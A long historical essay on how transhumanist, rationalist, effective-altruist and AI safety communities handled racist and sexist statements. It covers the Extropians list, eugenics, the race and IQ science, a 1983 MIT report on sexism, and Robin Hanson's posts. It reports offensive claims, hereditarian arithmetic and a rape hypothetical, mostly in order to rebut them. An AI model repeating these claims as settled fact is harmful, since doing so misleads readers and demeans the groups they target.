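# How AI safety and transhumanist communities have responded to members' past racist and sexist statements

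## The communities, the disputed claims and the possible responses

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond current human limits of body, mind and lifespan. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The two fields share several founders. Some of those founders, and some later funders and conference speakers, made statements about race, sex or eugenics that caused anger when they became widely known, often decades later. The best-known case is an email that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023. Employers, funders, conference organisers and online forums have had to decide whether and how to respond to such statements.

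### From transhumanists to AI safety researchers

Organised transhumanism took shape in California. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) recounts that Max More, a philosophy student from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. Their followers, who called themselves Extropians, hoped for very long lives, greater intelligence and expansion into space, and most of them distrusted the state.

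Their main meeting place was the Extropians email discussion list, which began in 1991 and attracted thousands of subscribers. The sociologist James Hughes, himself part of the movement, described the list unflatteringly in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). In a poll of early 2002, more than 80 per cent of Extropians were male and more than half were under 30. In a survey of the list, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Subscribers often attacked dissenters venomously, and some women left, citing an "adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argumentation".

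Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, hoping for a more politically diverse and academically respectable movement. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and the association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, according to Surf Wiki's *Transhumanism*.

By then some of the list's regulars had moved to blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, wrote long series of essays there about errors in human reasoning, then started the forum LessWrong in 2009. The readers of these two sites, and later of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, became the rationalist community. Many of them accepted Yudkowsky's argument that a machine much more intelligent than people could wipe them out unless its makers worked out how to give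 it the right goals.

Effective altruism (EA) began separately, among philosophers at Oxford and donors in the United States who wanted to find the most effective ways of doing good. Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the pledge organisation Giving What We Can in 2009. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum and the main EA conferences, followed in 2011. EA focused first on charity for poor countries, but some members then adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and EA became a major source of money and staff for AI safety. The AI safety field is older than EA. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

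A few careers show how much the groups overlapped. Bostrom went from the Extropians list to the World Transhumanist Association and then to FHI. Anders Sandberg, another regular on the list, founded the Swedish transhumanist group Aleph and later worked at FHI. Hanson brought his style of argument from the list to Overcoming Bias, which FHI initially sponsored. Yudkowsky posted on the list as a very young man before he helped build the rationalist community and the AI safety field.

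These men were unusually central, and their paths are weak evidence about the thousands who joined later. Many effective altruists joined because of the work on malaria and have never called themselves transhumanists. AI companies, universities and government institutes now employ safety researchers with no tie to any of these circles.

### Transhumanism and eugenics

Transhumanist ideas are older than the organisations. Eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity, was respectable among British scientists in the 1920s, on the left as well as the right. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in *Daedalus* (1923) that people would use genetics to become taller, healthier and smarter, and would grow fetuses in artificial wombs. In a 1929 essay, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal added bionic implants and space colonisation. Bostrom counts both essays among transhumanism's precursors.

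The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism". In *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), he proposed it as a name for his belief that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". It is uncertain whether Huxley coined the term. Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, calls the coinage contested, and Surf Wiki traces the term to a 1940 paper by the Canadian philosopher W. D. Lighthall.

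Huxley was vice-president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962, after he had published the passage on transhumanism. But he had also attacked Nazi racial theory in *We Europeans* (1935), written with the anthropologist A. C. Haddon. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile Torres and other critics argue that this link to eugenics discredits today's movements.

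### Coercion, parents' choices and claims about race

People in later disputes often conflate three views that a person can hold or reject separately: support for state-imposed eugenics, support for parents making genetic choices, and the belief that races differ innately in intelligence.

By Bostrom's account, American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Most of the victims were mentally disabled, but officials also targeted deaf people, blind people, epileptic people and orphans. Canada, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland also had state eugenics programmes, and Nazi Germany went on to murder millions of people it deemed inferior. Hardly anyone in the communities described here has defended compulsory sterilisation.

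Many transhumanists defend voluntary genetic choice. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) condemned the coercion of past eugenics programmes and the "racialist and classist assumptions" behind them. He argued that parents should be free to screen embryos to raise the chance of a healthy, happy and talented child, and that they may even have a moral duty to do so. He thought the law should leave the decision to their conscience except in extreme cases. The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues for a similar duty, which he calls "procreative beneficence". He holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, and that others may persuade them but not force them. For example, if one of two otherwise identical embryos has a gene that predisposes to asthma, he thinks the parents should implant the other.

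Some disability activists call such policies eugenic even when they are voluntary, as Bostrom acknowledged. The Behavior Genetics Association's *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025) warns that genetic information is at present a poor guide to a person's future behaviour, which undermines attempts to select embryos for "desirable" conduct. American parents can still pay to have embryos tested for behavioural traits, as Ghirardi, Van Hootegem and Harden pointed out in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026.

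The claim about race is an empirical one. Critics call it race science or scientific racism, and many adherents prefer "human biodiversity", or HBD. *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* sets out the assumptions that Shen and Feldman (2022) identify in the claim: that large genetic differences divide humanity into races, that differences between populations in important traits result straightforwardly from their genes, and that past adaptation is a simple explanation for those differences.

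Refuting these claims would not affect the case for embryo screening, and apologising for a remark about race does not mean renouncing genetic enhancement. But ideas about race and genetic improvement have been linked historically. American legislators used theories of "race improvement" to justify sterilisation laws, bans on interracial marriage and racial limits on immigration. That is why critics are slow to accept transhumanists' distinction between the two.

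### What geneticists say about race and intelligence

Professional genetics bodies reject the racial claim. In the American Society of Human Genetics' *Statement Regarding Concepts of "Good Genes" and Human Genetics* (2020), the society's president, Anthony Wynshaw-Boris, wrote that genetics does not divide humans into biologically distinct races, and that education, environment, wealth and health care often affect how people fare more than genes do. The Behavior Genetics Association calls genetic arguments about behavioural differences between socially defined groups "scientifically invalid". It adds that genetic differences among individuals within a population are much larger than those between populations.

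Some statements claim more than the evidence requires. In a letter on behalf of human genetics organisations, *Genomic research is at risk from ‘race science’ activists’ discredited ideas*, Newman and Georgiou (2024) wrote that race has "no biological or genetic basis". But ancestry is measurable. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated in 1972 that about 85 per cent of human genetic diversity lies within populations and only 6 per cent between races. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards replied in 2003 that many small differences, taken together, can reveal where a person's ancestors lived. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) explains that both were right. A computer program can sort people roughly by continent, but the clusters reflect isolation and gradual change across regions. When researchers set one such program to find six groups, the sixth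 was the Kalash, a small community in northwestern Pakistan.

Believers in the racial claim, often called hereditarians, now argue mainly from polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic associations with a trait. According to the same essay, the evidence here is also against them, because studies within families and tests of how well scores carry over from one population to another undercut comparisons between racial groups.

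Geneticists were less firm in 1976, when the Genetics Society of America stated in a resolution that there was no convincing evidence for or against an appreciable genetic difference in intelligence between races (Davide Serpico, *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy*, 2021). In *Origin of Race Differences in Intelligence Is Not a Scientific Question*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer doubts that science has any valid way to answer the question. Neither position supports asserting the genetic difference as a known fact.

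### Seeds, soils and heritability

Much of the confusion comes from heritability, the share of the differences in a trait among individuals in a population that is associated with genetic differences among them. In the simplest model, a trait is the sum of a genetic part and an independent environmental part, with variances V_G and V_E, and heritability is V_G / (V_G + V_E). Its value is specific to one population in one range of environments.

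In Lewontin's standard illustration from 1970, someone scatters one large handful of genetically varied seed on rich soil and another from the same sack on poor soil, keeping each plot perfectly uniform. All plants within a plot share the same environment, so V_E is zero and the heritability of height is 100 per cent. If the plants average 100 centimetres on rich soil and 70 on poor soil, soil accounts for the whole 30-centimetre gap, because the two handfuls have the same average genes. Had the seed come from two different sacks, part of the gap might have been genetic, but heritability within the plots could still have been 100 per cent, so we can't use that figure to distinguish the two cases.

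Lewontin concluded in *Herrnstein's Tricks*, a letter to The Harvard Crimson, that even if genes accounted for every difference in IQ among white Americans, this would not settle anything about differences between races. The philosopher Ned Block made the same argument against Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve* (1994) in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*. Block accepted, for the sake of argument, their estimate that IQ is 60 per cent heritable among whites, but still found it fallacious to infer a genetic gap between races from it.

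Hereditarians reply that they do not make the argument this refutes. Arthur Jensen, the psychologist whose 1969 paper set off the modern controversy, denied ever making the inference (the exchange is summarised in *Lewontin vs. Jensen debate*). In *Race, IQ and Heritability*, Sesardic (2000) accused philosophers of repeating a "master argument" without knowing the science, but he took no side on what causes the gap.

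The more careful hereditarian argument is that a purely environmental explanation would require implausibly large differences in environment. If heritability within each group is h² and the groups' averages differ by d standard deviations, environment alone can explain the gap only if the groups' average environments differ by d / √(1 − h²) standard deviations of environmental influence. For a gap of one standard deviation, that is about 1.6 at a heritability of 60 per cent and 2.2 at 80 per cent.

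The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the environmental difference between groups against the variation in environments within a group. That unit is useless when two groups differ in something that hardly varies within either. The environment doesn't vary at all within either of the two plots, so the formula requires an infinite environmental difference between them, even though the soil explains the whole difference between the plots. Racial discrimination could work in a similar way, since it affects nearly all members of one group and few of the other.

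The moral case against discrimination does not depend on the disputed factual claims. John Turner, who served on the Genetics Society of America's drafting committee in the 1970s, warned colleagues not to base that case on genetic equality, because doing so invites the reply that a genetic difference would justify discrimination. People who defend an offensive statement as a factual hypothesis are often arguing about something different from people who condemn it as an insult to human equality.

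### What a community can do

Geneticists had earlier tried several of the responses open to transhumanist and AI safety groups. The mildest is a public statement, and the Genetics Society of America struggled to agree on one. Some 1,100 members, nearly half the total, voted on a draft that criticised hereditarian theories, and Serpico reports that between 88 and 96 per cent approved each part. About 85 sent letters, some sharply critical. The society's president then wrote a more neutral version, which other members protested was too bland for anyone to disagree with. The compromise of 1976 appeared only in the society's own journal and had little effect.

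An investigation takes longer and can cover more. In 2021 the American Society of Human Genetics began a year-long inquiry into its past with a panel of geneticists, historians and social scientists, and published the results in *Facing Our History* (2023). Its board then apologized, in *Statement On The Report of the ASHG Facing Our History*, for the society's "involvement in and silence on" the misuse of genetics. In *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, Resta and Paul (2023) admired the society's willingness to admit its wrongs. The wrongs they list from the report include racial stereotypes about intelligence.

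An individual can also apologise. Readers then look at whether the apology withdraws the claim made alongside a slur or only expresses regret for the slur or the hurt it caused.

The other responses depend on what each party has the power to do. An employer can investigate or dismiss a member of staff. A funder can refuse a grant, ideally after due diligence, which means checking the applicant's record. Conference organisers can withdraw an invitation, usually because critics accuse them of platforming, or giving a speaker legitimacy by giving them a stage. Opponents of such withdrawals answer that hearing a speaker on one subject doesn't endorse what the speaker has said on another. Forum moderators can delete posts, ban users or ban whole topics, and must decide whether they are policing rudeness or opinions.

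Neither effective altruism nor the rationalist community has a membership roll, so nobody can expel anyone from either. The Centre for Effective Altruism can refuse a person entry to its conferences or ban an account from its forum, but it has no control over a professor's job or a blogger's readership.

A community can also do nothing. Its leaders may believe that a remark is too old to matter, that its author has changed, or that free inquiry requires tolerating it. They may also hope that the story will pass. Outsiders can't know which unless the leaders give their reasons.

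## AI laboratories and transhumanist mailing lists up to 2002

### Complaints from women at MIT

Complaints about sexism in AI research are older than the Extropians list. In *Barriers to Equality in Academia* (1983), women at the Laboratory for Computer Science and the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described how male colleagues treated them. The paper was based on a list of incidents compiled by nineteen graduate students and research staff, who asked to be cited only as a group, as MIT Computer Science Female Graduate Students and Research Staff.

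In autumn 1981, 13 of the 149 graduate students in computer science were women, a smaller share than in any other area of the department of electrical engineering and computer science. According to *Barriers to Equality*, staff had heard complaints since at least 1976. Marilyn Pierce, the administrator responsible for the department's graduate students, interviewed the women one by one and reported on their complaints in 1979. Two years later she and a colleague held monthly lunches for them, which made clear how severe the problems in computer science were. The women then began to meet weekly and wrote down incidents and remarks they had experienced, wording each one to hide who was involved.

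*Barriers to Equality* describes incidents ranging from slights to assault. A male student pushed a woman away from a shared machine while she was using it. Another burst into a class to ask the woman teaching it for her telephone number. A secretary told a woman that the host of a technical meeting would prefer female guests to swim in two-piece bathing suits. Male students sent obscene messages over the computer system, and colleagues sometimes demonstrated the system's graphics with a picture of a nude woman. One man put his hand on a colleague's breast while they were talking in her office.

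A faculty member told one woman that women did not make good engineers because boys build things while girls play with dolls. Another said he disliked supervising women because they cried when he criticised their work.

The MIT women offered a statistical explanation for such beliefs. Where women are rare, a professor may go years without meeting an exceptional one, while meeting several exceptional men. If one student in twenty is exceptional, regardless of sex, a group of 136 men and 13 women would include about seven exceptional men on average, with a roughly even chance of no exceptional women. A professor who judged by experience could easily conclude, wrongly, that men are more able.

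The women also argued that constant small slights could do at least as much damage as isolated acts of open discrimination. Their evidence shows what kinds of incidents occurred, but not how often. They had changed details to protect people's identities. Some men dismissed the list because they thought it took incidents out of context.

In *Barriers to Equality*, the women asked colleagues to change their behaviour first, hoping that attitudes would follow. The paper recommended that professors call on women as often as men, stop making personal remarks in professional settings, and be careful about asking students out. It asked the administration to publish a policy statement, set up a grievance procedure for both subtle inequities and overt discrimination, and appoint a committee to oversee improvements. It also asked MIT to recruit more women and keep records on students who left early.

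MIT's managers had responded before the women wrote the full report. Peter Elias, the department's associate head for computer science, received the list in spring 1982 and invited the faculty to discuss it over lunch. In his memo, which he quotes in *Barriers to Equality*, he warned against dismissing the complaints as oversensitivity. MIT's reputation might be frightening off applicants, he wrote, and women who avoided their own laboratories were missing a main part of graduate education. Computer science also produced more complaints of this kind than the rest of the department. A second lunch followed in April with Mary Rowe, special assistant to MIT's president.

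In May the women met Elias and the directors of both laboratories. They discussed circulating a revised list, holding an open meeting and writing the report, and all three happened. Students, faculty, research staff and support staff attended the open meeting on 20 May. Elias thought the discussions had made many people more sensitive but would not make the problems disappear.

Most men's reactions were positive, but a few men harassed women more than before, and others complained that the authors were "publicly airing dirty linen". Secretaries pointed out that several items on the original list demeaned them, and the authors removed these items before circulating it more widely. A group of men began to meet regularly to discuss the problem, and rejected the idea that men needed a list of dos and don'ts before anyone could hold them accountable. David Reed, a professor who praised the women's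 effort, had heard a rumour that several of them planned to leave after their master's degrees.

Later accounts suggest partial progress. The journalist Simson Garfinkel got his copy of the report from a woman professor who told him that things had become "a lot better". Garfinkel (1989), in *Computer Field Sexist*, agreed that sexism was less overt, but still saw gender as a dividing line among computer users. Strok (1992), in *Women in AI*, found that women made up 9 per cent of authors in three AI journals over four years. Dozens of women spoke to Strok about their work, but almost none would go on record about the obstacles they had met, and a few said they would lose their jobs if they did. One exception was Candace Sidner, who had published a paper in 1981 on women's difficulties at MIT. She now worked in a laboratory where six of the 22 principal researchers were women, which she thought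 was enough to change how people treated each other.

### The Extropians list and its archive

The evidence from MIT is mostly anonymous. On the Extropians list, by contrast, people usually signed their messages, and a public archive kept them.

More and Morrow's Extropy Institute owned the mailing list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats a list of notable members that includes, besides Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange and Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded AI research at MIT. At first, only the institute's members and other paying subscribers could take part, and most of them knew each other. Greg Burch, a lawyer and one of the institute's directors, wrote in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) that the institute dropped the fee in about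 1995 and many strangers joined.

The managers had already found the list hard to control. In 1993, when it was very busy, they tried a system for rating posters and messages, and also tried to limit how many messages each person could send. Timothy May, a former subscriber, called these measures "cures that were worse than the problem" in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996). He had left the list by early 1994, so his account of its later decline is hearsay.

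By 1996 the managers mainly enforced civility. *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (McFadzean, 1996) reproduces the rules that the list's manager sent to new subscribers. They banned fighting and insults, and even angry public replies to insults. A subscriber with a grievance could ask the list administrator to judge it, and an adjudicator heard appeals. Subscribers were also supposed to avoid "debating the basics", such as whether socialised medicine was a good idea.

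Burch's 1998 rules kept this emphasis. A complainant had to identify the offending message and certify that they had tried in good faith to settle the matter privately. The institute could expel anyone without notice, but it promised to try mediation first and to look for a panel of members who were not its officers to hear any appeal. Neither set of rules barred opinions about race or sex, so a subscriber could politely defend a racist claim without breaking a rule, while a target of the claim might break one by answering angrily.

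The mailing list's 1996 rules warned subscribers that others might forward their messages and that a public archive would keep them. That same year, Bostrom wrote the email for which he apologised in 2023.

The archive survived because several people kept copies. Wei Dai, one of the original participants, hosts an index of the messages, and the raw data are also online. A programmer found the index hard to navigate, so he or she used Anthropic's AI model Claude to build a searchable version. It initially held about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, written over about eight years. Adrian Tymes, who had used the old list, then pointed out that subscribers had moved to a new platform after technical trouble. The programmer added that archive too, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over 20 years. Anyone can now look up everything a particular person wrote there. Few people's casual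 conversations from the 1990s are so open to scrutiny, but readers can also see the thread around a message, which helps them judge it fairly.

### Hughes's essay and the "neo-Nazi" label

In April 2001, a dispute about Extropians and race arose outside the mailing list, when MIT students argued over a packet that an Extropian student group had sent to freshmen. Chris Lass, who had received the packet, saw nothing racist or sexist in it. He said the group was arguing that affirmative action degrades women and minorities by setting a lower bar for their admission. Scott (2001) quoted this defence in *Extropian Lies*, a post to an MIT discussion list, and called it the group's "lie".

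The following January, Hughes announced his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism* on the Extropians list. He had written it in 2001 and revised it in 2002. In the abstract, he traced the movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and said that it was becoming more diverse. But he also reported that "neo-Nazi" transhumanism had emerged. He wanted transhumanists to distance themselves from their anarcho-capitalist roots and their "authoritarian mutations" by committing to liberal democracy.

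Yudkowsky asked Hughes to remove the phrase "neo-Nazi" from the abstract. In *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), he argued that it suggested a large, organised and accepted faction, when the case concerned "a lone idiot" who had tried to join a webring, a set of linked websites. The webring had shut down and re-formed under a new charter to keep him out. Yudkowsky warned that people who read only the abstract would remember that transhumanism had something to do with Nazism.

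The webring is an early example of transhumanists excluding someone over racism, though they had to dissolve their group to do it. Yudkowsky's complaint about proportion was reasonable if this man was the entire fringe, but Anders Sandberg later wrote on the list that he had repeatedly come across a "small cluster" of such people. That would justify discussing them in the essay, though the abstract didn't indicate how few they were.

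Others were more concerned about whether Hughes spoke for the World Transhumanist Association, in which he had become active. Hughes had quoted a man named Rasmussen in the essay. In response, More accused Rasmussen of "Eurocentric bigotry" and asked whether Hughes was praising Rasmussen on the association's behalf. Hughes (2002), in *RE: Politics of transhumanism and the WTA*, answered that he had written the essay before joining and that it did not represent the association's views. He still defended Rasmussen's remark that left-wing opinions were rare on the list. Hughes, a democratic socialist, said that subscribers had routinely flamed him there over eight years.

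Yudkowsky sat on the association's ten-member executive committee and admitted he did not yet know how much Hughes's opinions would shape the association. He said he would leave if it began publishing papers that treated belief in the Singularity, a future leap to greater-than-human intelligence, as a passive form of millenarian religion.

In 2002 the association's board formally declared doctrines of racial or ethnic supremacy incompatible with transhumanism's tolerance and humanist roots, and said that organisations advocating them were unwelcome as affiliates. The board could enforce this rule on affiliation, but the rule gave the association no power over who read or wrote on the Extropians list, which belonged to a different organisation.

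An outside critic, the Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), also distinguished transhumanists from the racist fringe, acknowledging in *Advocates for transhuman* that most of them rejected explicitly racist eugenics. Its objection, which a statement against racial supremacy does not answer, was that transhumanists, in its view, shared traditional eugenicists' obsession with using genetic and reproductive technology to create superior human beings.

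### White nationalists on an open list

In early September 2002, subscriber Amara Graps reported that members of Stormfront, a white nationalist web forum, seemed to be reading the list and sharing what they found. In *Re: META: Our open list* (2002), Sandberg replied that Hughes had been right about a small overlap with the "eugenics/racist community". He thought these people counted as transhumanists if transhumanism only meant believing in transformative technology, but not if it continued the humanism of the Enlightenment.

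Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, asked what either had to do with racism. Sandberg answered that Enlightenment humanists believed that all people share a dignity and a capacity for reason, whereas racists claim that differences between races or cultures should lead to different treatment. He said racists also tend to think that each race has an essence it must not lose. He compared this to Francis Fukuyama's argument that changing human nature would be immoral, and doubted that racists would accept much technological transformation. He added that people on the list discussed a "generalized humanity" that included AIs, aliens and uplifted animals.

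This is a strong reason for a transhumanist not to be a white nationalist. It is less useful for deciding what to do about someone who claims that races differ in average intelligence but says that everyone deserves equal treatment. By Sandberg's definition that person might not be a racist, though many critics would disagree.

Subscribers also argued about whether to allow the topic. Harvey Newstrom wanted to block it like spam. He listed "Are some races inherently brighter than others?" among the questions that would never be resolved there, along with whether guns are good or bad and whether people are born gay. He denied being afraid of the subject and said he was just tired of it. Another subscriber opposed any censorship. Atkins (2002), in *Re: META: Our open list*, conceded that Newstrom was probably right about the endless repetition, but she thought people who hoped to transform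 humanity had to learn to discuss politics and religion without flame wars. She considered simply avoiding such arguments a weak position.

Newstrom's proposal was practical because a moderator could apply it without judging anyone's motives. But it treated racial claims like any other tiresome topic, and a Black subscriber might want to hear that the claims were wrong, not just off-topic.

The racists had meanwhile turned against the World Transhumanist Association. A subscriber forwarded a post claiming that the association was liberal because most of its leaders were Jews, and listing Sandberg as one. Sandberg found this hilarious. He saw the main danger as "guilt by association", because being too close to such people might make transhumanists look stupid too.

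Burch, by then the institute's vice-president, addressed the visitors on 7 September. In *Racism* (2002), he called racism "primitive and regressive thinking" based on a few superficial physical traits. He wrote that the list was an open forum but that "racists are not welcome here". He announced no expulsions or rule changes.

### The Extropy Institute's inclusion statement

Three days later More proposed a permanent statement for the institute's website, citing "recent activity by racists". His draft, in *META: Proposed Inclusion statement for ExI* (2002), welcomed everyone who shared most of the Extropian Principles, regardless of race, sex, sexual preference, nationality or ethnicity. It called the traditional divisions between people irrelevant, and especially absurd given what humans might become. It also said the institute would refuse to support any group with "exclusionary and hate-based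 views".

Yudkowsky supported the idea and posted a version he considered stronger. He replaced the refusal to support hateful groups with explicit opposition to anyone who tried to force their own physical or psychological definition on others. This included both racist groups and groups that wanted to outlaw consensual self-transformation. His wording made opposition to racism part of a general principle of self-determination, but it also put people who wanted to ban human enhancement in the same sentence as white nationalists.

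Dan Fabulich asked why More had left religion, political party, age and disability off his list. More replied he had listed traits that people do not choose and that have no bearing on being an Extropian. He said people choose their religion and politics, and some political views conflicted with the principles. He was willing to add disability but thought it too obvious to need saying.

Fabulich (2002), in *Re: Hard questions*, disagreed on that point. He argued that long-standing members did not need the statement, and that it was for newcomers who could not tell Extropians from supposedly transhumanist racists and might suspect the group of seeing itself as a master race. He thought a sentence about disability would help reassure them. He also wanted to mention age, because Yudkowsky had joined in his early teens and might have stayed away if he had thought he was too young.

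The longest argument began when Simon Smith suggested adding that "diversity is desirable" because it leads to more diversity of thought. He wrote that the movement would not be very dynamic if all transhumanists had the same race, gender, age, religion and upbringing. Yudkowsky objected that difference for its own sake is seldom rational. He argued that race was irrelevant, so neither racial diversity nor racial unity had value, and that to value diversity was "to abandon colorblindness". He could not see how having only transhumanists of one race and body type would affect anyone's thinking.

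Atkins replied that "cognition is not everything" and asked whether Yudkowsky meant to admit only people who met his own standard of rationality. He said he did not. He added that other transhumanists could value racial diversity if they wished, but that a statement on behalf of all of them should stay neutral.

Atkins's main argument was that marginalised people needed to know they were welcome, so openness was worth declaring as a policy even if race made no difference to how Yudkowsky treated anyone. Yudkowsky agreed to such a declaration. He said he was willing to reassure people who had suffered from racism, but that he did not have to accept the "illusory concept" of race to feel compassion for them.

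They now nearly agreed on policy, but they still disagreed about what it means to ignore race. Atkins argued that race "is a difference when it is treated as a difference", and that some differences matter to people's self-image. She wanted members to feel "fully seen", and feared that an organisation might accept them only to the extent that they resembled everyone else. As a compromise, she suggested saying that Extropians valued diversity in all forms and shared a common core of values and goals.

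Yudkowsky rejected this on 13 September. He wrote that he did not value diversity in all forms, since he valued only one answer to "2 + 2". He agreed that some people did not feel fully accepted and called this "a problem that needs to be solved", but he thought declaring racial diversity valuable was a shortsighted solution. He reminded Atkins that he had backed the inclusion statement from the start and opposed only the later addition.

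Atkins had the better answer to his question about thinking. If people treat someone differently because of race, that person will have different experiences and may notice things others miss, even though race has no biological essence. Yudkowsky could have accepted this and still valued the experience rather than the race. His position is quite different from white nationalism, which requires race to matter. But the organisers could not have learned from a colour-blind statement alone whether anyone was staying away, or why.

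The two ended their discussion without agreeing on a sentence about diversity, although Burch had already written on the institute's behalf that Extropian values encourage "tolerance and diversity". More had told Fabulich that his priority was action rather than philosophical debate, and that the statement did not cover posting to the Extropians list, which had its own rules. Fabulich expected the draft to go online at once and be revised later.

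## Blogs, a cancelled talk and a renamed conference, 2006 to 2021

The Extropy Institute's managers had enforced civility on the Extropians list but mostly left opinions alone. When regulars of the list moved to blogs, a blog's owner could decide which subjects to raise, and the owners of Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex made different choices about race and politics.

### How the blogs treated race and neoreaction

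In February 2007 Yudkowsky published an essay on Overcoming Bias, "Politics is the Mind-Killer". He argued that people treat political arguments like soldiers, defending every argument on their own side and attacking every one on the other. He therefore advised people teaching clear thinking to avoid examples from current politics unless the subject required them. His advice became a norm on LessWrong, where many users discouraged political posts. Like Harvey Newstrom's 2002 proposal to block questions about race, the norm discouraged racial claims without answering them.

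Neoreaction made this harder. Neoreactionaries reject democracy and want a government closer to a monarchy or a company run by a chief executive, and some believe that races differ innately in intelligence. A few read and commented on the rationalist blogs. In November 2013, the journalist Klint Finley described the movement in TechCrunch and mentioned its overlap with LessWrong. Yudkowsky replied that LessWrong explicitly favoured the Enlightenment and had no connection with the neoreactionary blog More Right.

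Scott Alexander preferred to argue against neoreactionary ideas. In 2013 he wrote a long summary of them, as persuasive as he could make it, and then an even longer rebuttal, "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ". He kept race and gender out of some of his blog's open comment threads, and a friendly blogger ran a parallel thread for those topics. Later, such arguments on his readers' Reddit forum went into a weekly "Culture War" thread, which volunteers moderated.

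The thread lasted about three years. Alexander ended its connection with his blog in 2019, after strangers had urged his friends to cut ties with him and someone posing as a patient had tried to get him fired from his clinic. He thought the thread's reputation as a gathering place for neo-Nazis was absurd. In his survey, 7 per cent of participants identified as alt-right and one person as a neo-Nazi. The survey did not measure how often each group posted, and a few per cent of a large readership can write many comments.

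Observers also disagreed about how racist the neoreactionaries were. In the comments on *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident*, a 2020 post on the EA Forum, one person wrote that white nationalists were present "in substantial numbers" in online spaces close to EA, and gave neoreaction as an example. Another said he had debated several neoreactionaries and found them mainly interested in centralised government. He said he had often seen neoreactionaries near the community argue against white nationalism, but conceded that the ones he met were probably less extreme than the rest.

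### Hanson's posts on rape and sex

Robin Hanson used his blog to question widely held moral intuitions. In 2009 he asked why the law punishes rape far more than cuckoldry, by which he meant a wife deceiving her husband into raising another man's child. He argued that cuckoldry harms a person's reproduction more than rape does, so people should have evolved to feel about as strongly about it. Readers objected that rape is violent and traumatic.

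In 2010 he changed the example to meet that objection. He imagined a man who drugs a woman and rapes her "gently", leaving her with no injury or memory of it. He predicted that most people would still want a heavier penalty for the rapist than for the deceiving wife, and asked for explanations other than bias in favour of women. Three years later he added a warning that readers might find the post disturbing.

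The statistician Andrew Gelman returned to the post in *Truth is more realistic than fiction* (2025), after Gisèle Pelicot testified in France that her husband had drugged her for years and brought other men to rape her. He argued that such a rape is never "gentle" or "silent" in reality, and that Hanson had minimised a real crime by adding impossible qualifiers to it. Some of Gelman's readers defended Hanson's method. One pointed out that philosophers routinely use unrealistic cases, and that examining why something is wrong does not excuse it. Another noted that Hanson's argument assumes that rape is very bad, since he wanted to show that cuckoldry is very bad too.

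That is a fair account of what Hanson was trying to prove, but his comparison still fails. As another commenter on Gelman's post replied, rape violates a person's right to control their own body, whether or not they remember it. Hanson removed the injury and the memory from his example but not this violation, so he did not show that only bias could explain the difference in punishment.

The second controversy began in April 2018, after a man killed pedestrians with a van in Toronto. He had praised "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. Hanson asked why people who worry about unequal incomes do not also worry about unequal access to sex. In Slate, Jordan Weissmann asked whether Hanson was "America's Creepiest Economist". In *Own Troll*, the philosopher Holbo (2018) thought Hanson was baiting supporters of economic redistribution with a bad argument,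 because it is easy to explain why someone might favour redistributing goods but oppose rape.

Hanson had not proposed forcing anyone to have sex, and Econlib (2018) objected that Slate had misleadingly called him "the Sex Redistribution Professor". In *Responses to Sex Inequality Critics*, Hanson answered nine articles one by one. He wrote that he meant women as well as men, that he had little interest in incels, and that he had not suggested a right to sex. He argued that income redistribution leaves employers and workers free to refuse each other, and that policies on sex could likewise let either person refuse any act. He also denied that it minimised rape to say other acts were as harmful.

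His critics had often attributed to him a policy he did not hold. Their criticism of his timing was better founded, because he had used a mass killing to introduce the subject and then said he was not much interested in the group the killer admired.

### EA Munich cancels a talk

In mid-July 2020 the eight volunteers who ran the local group EA Munich invited Hanson to speak online about reforming tort law, the law on compensation for harm. They expected 25 to 30 people. On 4 August, while they were advertising the talk to other institutions, they learned about his posts on rape and sex and the criticism those posts had drawn.

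According to their public statement, EA Munich (2020), the organisers then asked CEA for advice, debated the matter and voted six to one to cancel, with one neutral. They planned a discussion of "cancel culture" for existing members instead.

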